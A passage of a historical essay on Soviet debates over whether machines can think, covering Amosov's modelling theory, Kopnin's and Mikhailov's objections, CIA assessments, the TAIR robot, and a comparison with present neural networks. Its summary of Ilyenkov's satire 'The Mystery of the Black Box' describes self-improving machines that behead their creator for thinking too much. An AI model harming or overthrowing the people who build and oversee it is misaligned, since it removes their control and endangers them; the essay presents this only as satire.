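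Amosov could say that he had never left society out, because he meant to model a person living among others, who weighs their feelings as the tired man weighs those of his wife and his neighbour. This only partly answers the objection, because a programmer could type in the models of the wife and the neighbour, and the machine would have a description of some people without ever having dealt with any. Mikhailov was asking how such models arise. Amosov's theory allows for an answer, since it gives experience and upbringing a large role. Mikhailov would have found it much harder to dismiss a machine that formed its models of people by working with them. Such a machine would still not have satisfied Kopnin, who held that a machine has no purposes of its own and so can only be a tool of society rather than a member of it.

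### Programs, needs and creativity

Kopnin argued that the purposes a machine serves belong to the people who use it. A combine harvester does not eat the grain it gathers, he wrote, and a computer that controls a salt works has no use for salt. He thought that, strictly speaking, it is a person who translates a text or solves an equation with the computer's help, just as the astronomer and not the telescope observes the stars.

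Kopnin nevertheless refused to set any limit to what machines could do. The French neurologist Paul Cossa had listed things he considered beyond them, including learning, criticism, invention and moving from the concrete to the abstract. Kopnin thought that Marxists who made such lists were harming both philosophy and cybernetics, because engineers kept passing the limits. Engineers were already working on machines that learn. He quoted with approval Glushkov's statement that artificial systems can in principle model any form of human thought, as far as information processing goes.

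Kopnin thought a machine might one day do everything a thinker does and still not think. Much of his disagreement with Kolmogorov, who defined thinking by function, is therefore about what the word means. Kopnin also considered the idea of machines with will and emotions that could reproduce and evolve. He thought people spread this idea mainly to cause a sensation, and added that such a machine would stop being a machine and turn imperceptibly into a human being. Here he nearly conceded the argument, because Kolmogorov had not insisted on calling his artificial thinking beings machines.

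On creativity, Kopnin used an old distinction between understanding and reason. Understanding works within a given scheme, as in a calculation, and like Engels, he thought animals had it too. Reason examines the concepts themselves and can replace the scheme. His example was Albert Michelson's experiment, which failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Hendrik Lorentz tried to fit the result into the ether theory, while Albert Einstein saw it as the basis for a new theory. Kopnin thought computers already surpassed individual people in understanding, but he attributed reason only to humans.

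Veniamin Pushkin and Arkady Ursul attacked this distinction in a 1979 book that Chukhrov discusses. They argued that what reason discovers becomes formal procedure over time, so understanding is former reason, and refusing to count it as thought defines thought too narrowly. Chukhrov contrasts this with Ilyenkov's view that a procedure is no longer thinking once it is formal, and that nothing guarantees a way back from it to a new idea. A student can now derive by rule results for which Einstein had no rule, and a machine could do the same. This explains how machines can do work that once took a genius, but it doesn't give an example of a machine making the original discovery.

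The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had a more useful reply. He wrote that nothing is easier than producing new ideas, because a kaleidoscope or the entrails of a sheep will supply plenty if suitably interpreted, and that intelligence is needed to select the good ones. Kopnin quoted the kaleidoscope remark as an example of confusion. But Ashby's view turns a dispute about the nature of creativity into a testable question about how well a machine selects ideas. Amosov's own program of search would have to pass the same test.

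Ilyenkov made fun of machines that cannot question their goals in "The Mystery of the Black Box" (1968). In it, a scientist called Adam Adamich builds machines that improve themselves. One of them, a thinking ear, learns to hear everything on the planet. There is no sound in space, so it has nothing left to learn, but its program still requires it to improve. A person in the ear's position could decide that hearing was no longer worth improving. The machines set up a Black Box to swallow contradictions like the ear's. In the end they cut off Adam Adamich's head for thinking too much and replace it with a memory device.

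The story describes a real difficulty for a machine with a single fixed goal, though it is satire and proves nothing about machines in general. A machine built on Amosov's theory would have several competing needs and could give up one pursuit for another. A designer would still have chosen those needs, but people do not choose needs such as hunger either.

Mikhailov mocked a passage in Amosov's 1965 book that traces vanity back to the pleasure of stroking and affectionate sounds, but he also raised a more serious question. If thinking is only receiving and processing information, robots could already do it, so why did Amosov expect an artificial intellect only in the future? The robots' lack of feelings would not explain the delay, because Amosov held that feelings were programs too. Mikhailov suspected that talk of "technical difficulties" hid a failure to understand what thinking is.

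Amosov's answer, which Mikhailov himself quotes, is that organisms differ from technical control systems mainly in having many more levels. On this view, thinking is a matter of degree, and the robots of the day had very little of it. This is consistent, but it leaves open how many levels a system needs to think.

Mikhailov also argued that if the structure of the brain determines how people process information, then free will is a fiction, creativity is an instinct, and it is a mystery why human thoughts match the world. But Amosov did not think that all programs are inborn. In his network, experience changes the connections, which can explain why the models come to resemble what the animal has encountered. Mikhailov quotes Amosov's description of man as a "self-teaching and self-adjusting system", but his argument treats the brain as complete at birth.

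Amosov wrote that a person's activity rests on a program inside him and that there can be no free will as opposed to determinism. If he was right, the objection that a machine only carries out its program applies equally to a person, whose programs come from heredity and upbringing. Many readers will find this unacceptable, as Mikhailov did. He insisted that people create values that nature does not contain, just as the physics of sound waves does not contain the joy in Beethoven's Ninth Symphony. But he did not explain how anyone gets from sharing a spoon to composing a symphony, and this gap is at least as large as the one in Amosov's theory of creation.

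### The reception of Amosov's book

*The “Bible” of the Biocybernetics Department* describes the reaction of Soviet scientific circles to the 1965 book as "weakly aggressive". There was no official rejection, though there certainly would have been five or ten years earlier, and the department continued its work without interference. Psychologists had begun to openly treat mental processes as information processing. The old doctrines were weaker but still influential, and bookshops still shelved psychology under "The Theory of Marxism-Leninism". Amosov was also a deputy of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, which "apparently" helped make his theories ideologically acceptable.

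This is the department's own history, and its members had an interest in presenting their founding book as both daring and successful. The part about the Supreme Soviet is a plausible guess. Amosov's fame as a surgeon may also have helped, and it is hard to say which protected him more. It is easier to confirm that he could go on working, since he published a book on the artificial mind in 1969 and another with colleagues in 1973. *Algorithm of intellect and its evolution* (Amosov, 1979), on the same subject, appeared in the journal *Kibernetika*.

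Mikhailov had no reason to flatter the department, so he is a better source on what philosophers disliked in the book. He was sarcastic about it and cited Lenin against the kind of view he found there, but he relied mainly on argument. Kopnin's philosophy is harder to separate from politics. A political publishing house in Kyiv printed 7,000 copies of his booklet, and he devoted many pages to the claim that computers threaten people only under capitalism. These things don't bear on whether a machine can think, but his argument about a machine made of nerve cells does, and it doesn't depend on the party programme. Kopnin also called the earlier Soviet hostility to cybernetics a regrettable mistake.

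In *A gépi gondolkodás lehetőségének tagadásával kapcsolatos szemléleti korlátokról* ("On the Limits of Outlook Connected with Denying the Possibility of Machine Thinking"), the Hungarian writer Gáspár (1976) reviewed the arguments of 15 to 25 years before. He thought those who denied that machines could think were wrong, but stressed that most of their views came from attempts to examine the philosophical problems of cybernetics objectively.

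Ilyenkov was no spokesman for the authorities. In April 1954 he and Valentin Korovikov presented fifteen theses on philosophy and society that, in the words of the sympathetic *Finding Evald Ilyenkov* (2022), "blew apart official views". Twenty years later Boris Ukraintsev, an engineer who had held a post in the party's Central Committee, became director of the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow and set up a section there for the philosophical problems of cybernetics. Chukhrov cites the philosopher Andrei Maidansky, who writes that the appointment had devastating consequences for Ilyenkov. By then party officials supported cybernetics, and Ilyenkov, one of its sharpest critics, was under pressure.

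## What the models and robots showed

In 1968 Amosov proposed a way to test theories like his own. Specialists would turn their ideas about the brain, the body or society into a model that runs by itself, compare its behaviour with the original's, and correct it until the two agreed. He called such models heuristic because specialists would use experience and intuition to fill in the quantities that nobody had measured. By 1975 his department had simulated several mental programs and built a robot that could drive itself through a park.

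### Three ways to build a working model

A book can describe a very complex system, but the description is static. The reader has to imagine the system in action, and he adds his own bias to the writer's. Equations are more exact, but in biology and psychology they could so far describe only isolated relationships. Amosov therefore wanted working models, and he compared three ways of making them.

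One type of model was a special electronic circuit, a kind of analogue computer. Each component represents a part of the original, and its voltage or pulse rate represents what that part is doing. All the components act at once, as the organs of a body do, whereas a digital computer has to process simultaneous events one after another. Amosov thought this advantage outweighed the considerable difficulties. Components have physical quirks, and it is hard to make them retain information, grow stronger with use or form new connections.

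Amosov also considered the block algorithm, a computer program divided into blocks that each transform information by a fixed procedure. He thought it was adequate for limited tasks where the timing of the steps doesn't matter, such as diagnosis, translation or even "machine conversation", but a poor way to model a system whose parts keep changing one another.

Amosov preferred to build a model as a network of elements, somewhat like a network of nerve cells, and calculate its behaviour on a computer. He complained that people wrongly called these models neural networks, since an element could just as well be a heart, a team of workers or a whole social group. The modeller first decides what the model is for, because this determines the level of detail and the time scale. A model of acute illness has to follow changes over minutes and hours, and a model of physical training over months. The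 modeller then draws the connections, lists everything that affects each element, and drops whatever seems inessential. Each element also needs a "characteristic", a rule that relates its outputs to its inputs. Algebraic equations give the level at which an output settles, and differential equations describe how it gets there.

Nobody could solve such equations exactly for a large network, so Amosov proposed to work by approximation. In an invented example with two elements, the heart's output *q* and the blood pressure *p*, the pressure settles at *p* = 2*q*, and a reflex restrains the heart so that its output settles at *q* = 9 − *p*. To find a steady state, the modeller guesses a value for *q*. A guess of 2 gives *p* = 4 and then *q* = 5, which does not match the guess. A guess of 3 gives *p* = 6 and then *q* = 3, so the model is in balance.

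When the person starts to climb stairs, the heart's rule becomes *q* = 12 − *p*, and the new balance is *q* = 4 and *p* = 8. To see how the model gets there, the modeller divides time into short intervals and recalculates both elements at the end of each. If each element moves halfway to its required value in each interval, the pressure runs 6, 6, 7.5, 9, 9.4, 8.6 and gradually settles at 8.

This overshoot comes from the feedback between the two elements, not from a rule written to produce it, and a verbal description could easily miss it. If real patients' pressure did not rise so far above its final level, a specialist would change the guessed speeds.

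### The obstacles

Amosov thought that networks could in principle model any system, but he did not expect good models soon. Researchers could not see the fine molecular structure of living things, so they had to start at a higher level and perhaps lose the most valuable information. Physiology and psychology had accumulated many facts and theories but hardly any usable numbers, and he believed that researchers would have to repeat the experiments with better equipment. If a model had several thousand elements, computers would take so long to recalculate them all at short intervals that the results would lose their value. No program could turn a verbal description into a picture of a structure, as the cortex does. The specialists who studied complex systems also did not know enough mathematics and cybernetics.

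Amosov used heuristic modelling to work around missing numbers. He called a heuristic model a modern kind of hypothesis and hoped it would direct experimenters to new questions and save them unnecessary work. But the more values a modeller can adjust, the easier it is to make a model agree with anything. If a psychologist adjusts fifty guessed numbers until a model reproduces ten known facts about fear, the agreement is weak evidence that fear works that way. The evidence would be much stronger if the model then predicted a fact that the psychologist hadn't used to adjust it. Amosov's procedure of gradually fitting the model to the original did not include this check.

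Other Soviet researchers were already making such checks. *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR*, a CIA report covering work up to 1964, describes how Mark Ayzerman in Moscow taught a machine to recognise five handwritten digits. He trained it on 40 versions of each digit and tested it on another 120, and it got 83 to 89 percent right. The machine also set the boundaries between the digits itself, so no expert had to estimate them.

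### An early model and the American view

American intelligence analysts followed this work because they thought machines able to make decisions could help the Soviet government run its economy. The CIA judged Soviet research on artificial intelligence to be about as advanced as American research and expected it to progress at least as fast. It attributed this to strong official support. However, it thought Soviet research on self-organising systems had been two or three years behind in 1961.

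The results that the analysts reported from Kyiv came from people building reading machines. Vladimir Kovalevsky's machine reportedly failed to recognise only 2 of 35,000 typewritten numbers, although some were half-printed or distorted. In the same report, the analysts described Amosov as the leader of a 1962 seminar on biocybernetics. Its topics ranged from how nerves encode information to "thinking and the psychic activity of man". They cited the seminar as a sign that students in Kyiv could get advanced training, and gave no opinion of Amosov's theory.

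The CIA's *Major Developments in the SovBloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) contains a block diagram of "Amosov's model of the Psyche", which takes in a word and puts out a word. An "intellectual" program recognises words and phrases using a short-term and a permanent memory. An "emotional" program rates the input as harmful or useful, pleasant or unpleasant, and the two programs can influence each other. The modellers based the emotional program on the behaviour of a particular person, so a model of a nervous man could in principle react to the word "fire" differently from a model of a calm one. The intellectual program could improve its answers as the permanent memory changed.

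This was a first attempt to build Amosov's idea that feelings help control thought into a machine. But "harmful" was only a rating of a word, because fire could not harm the model. The design also looks more like the block algorithms Amosov would criticise in 1968 than the networks he came to prefer.

The CIA called the model simple and did not say how well it worked. In the same report, the analysts concluded that participants at a 1965 conference on neurocybernetics in Rostov-on-Don had not answered the basic question of how to create "an artificial intellect", though people from many fields and several countries were at least talking about it. The analysts relied mainly on Soviet publications, so their reports are better evidence of what Soviet scientists were attempting than of what their machines could do.

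### The simulations of 1973

In 1973 Amosov and colleagues proposed semantic networks for evaluating situations, planning, making decisions and forming concepts, and described some experiments. That year Amosov also published a book on such simulations, *Automata and Intelligent Behavior*, with Kasatkin, Kasatkina and Talaev.

These four programs depend on one another. Suppose a traveller comes to a river. To evaluate the situation, he has to recognise that the water is deep and that he wants to reach the far bank. A plan might connect "river" with "bridge" and "bridge" with "walk upstream". If there is also a boat, he has to decide between the bridge and the boat, and the concept of a "crossing" covers both. In a semantic network, these steps become activity that passes along the connections from one meaning to the next.

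A simulation of this kind tests a theory more strictly than a verbal account does, because a program cannot run if its author has left out a step. Amosov's 1965 theory had many gaps that a reader could fill without noticing. But a program that runs may still plan quite differently from a person. To pass Amosov's own test, it would also have to make the choices, and preferably the mistakes, that people make in the same situation. The experimenters also do much of the thinking themselves if they choose the meanings and connect "river" to "bridge".

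### TAIR

Amosov strongly objected when members of his department wanted to build robots, which he saw as a digression. According to *The “Bible” of the Biocybernetics Department*, they reassured him. Ernst Kussul, who later succeeded him as head of the department, began and led the work. Between 1972 and 1975, the group built TAIR, the first autonomous transport robot in the Soviet Union.

TAIR was a motorised three-wheeled barrow with a rangefinder to measure the distance to objects and touch sensors to register contact with them. A neural network built from transistor circuits, which served as its nodes, and resistors, which connected them, controlled the robot. TAIR therefore combined two of the methods that Amosov had compared in 1968, networks and special circuits. All its nodes could act at once, and the barrow did not have to carry a computer, which would have been a serious burden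 at the time.

The group tested TAIR in the park beside Amosov's heart clinic, where the department then had its rooms. They gave the robot the coordinates of a point, and it was supposed to drive there without hitting people, trees or benches. If a bench stood in the way, the robot had to turn away from its target for a while and then head for it again. Kussul's group made a short film of the robot and showed it in 1975 at the Fourth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Tbilisi. *Transport Robot with Network Control System* (Amosov, Kussul and Fomenko, 1975), their conference paper, described the network's inputs and general structure and set out a programme for refining it.

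The tests convinced the department that a network built in hardware could control a fully autonomous robot. They also showed how complicated it was to organise a robot's interaction with a natural environment, and that the network would have to be trainable. When builders use ordinary resistors, they fix the strength of each connection by choosing the part. They can't foresee everything that will happen in a park, and the network can't learn from events they didn't plan for. Later the department built MALYSH (1979) to study trainable networks, STAR (1980–1981) to develop controls for a robot truck loader, and MAVR (1984–1986), ordered by the Ministry of Defence, to cross rough ground.

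A robot that avoids obstacles shows that a network can turn sensor signals into purposeful movement without a person steering it. A simulation shows less, because its programmer decides how the benches and pedestrians behave. But avoiding obstacles is still weak evidence of thinking. A simple rule such as "turn away from anything close, then turn back towards the target" might produce much the same path, and many insects manage as well without anything like human thought. TAIR did not need a concept of a bench as something to sit on, or a model of what a pedestrian wanted. People also chose its destination, so it did not answer Kopnin's objection that a machine serves only its users' purposes.

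### The forecast

*Modeling of intelligence* appeared in English translation while Kussul's group was working on TAIR. In it, Amosov predicted that models would ultimately surpass human intelligence, based on the successes of modelling and on what physiologists were learning about the brain. He also thought artificial intelligence could greatly accelerate science.

Amosov probably expected machines to go further than people because of their capacity. In his 1968 booklet he had written that improved computers might be able to build complex models almost without limit. But capacity helps only if the builders know what to put into the machine, and he had explained in the same booklet why they mostly did not. The robot barrow in the park did not supply the missing measurements of living brains, and it did not have to understand sentences. The department's results made his forecast a little more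 plausible by showing that networks could do something useful, but they came nowhere near testing it.

Half a century later, the leading AI systems are neural networks, so Amosov preferred the right method. But he expected experts to estimate the characteristics of each element, whereas training on huge amounts of data now sets billions of connections automatically. Something like his levels of models can develop during training. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model made by the company Anthropic, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, internally represented "Texas" on the way to answering "Austin". Designers do not build in hunger or fear to drive such a network, and it has no SUT that strengthens one model and suppresses the rest. Its "attention" consists of many learned mechanisms that draw on different parts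 of a text at once. By 2025 there was also good evidence of machine creativity. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests select the better ones. The system discovered a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Volker Strassen's method of 1969, applied twice, needs 49. It is an example of the "program of search" that Amosov had left unspecified. His forecast has come true for some kinds of intellectual work, though much later than he expected and without the step-by-step match to human thought that he thought would come first.
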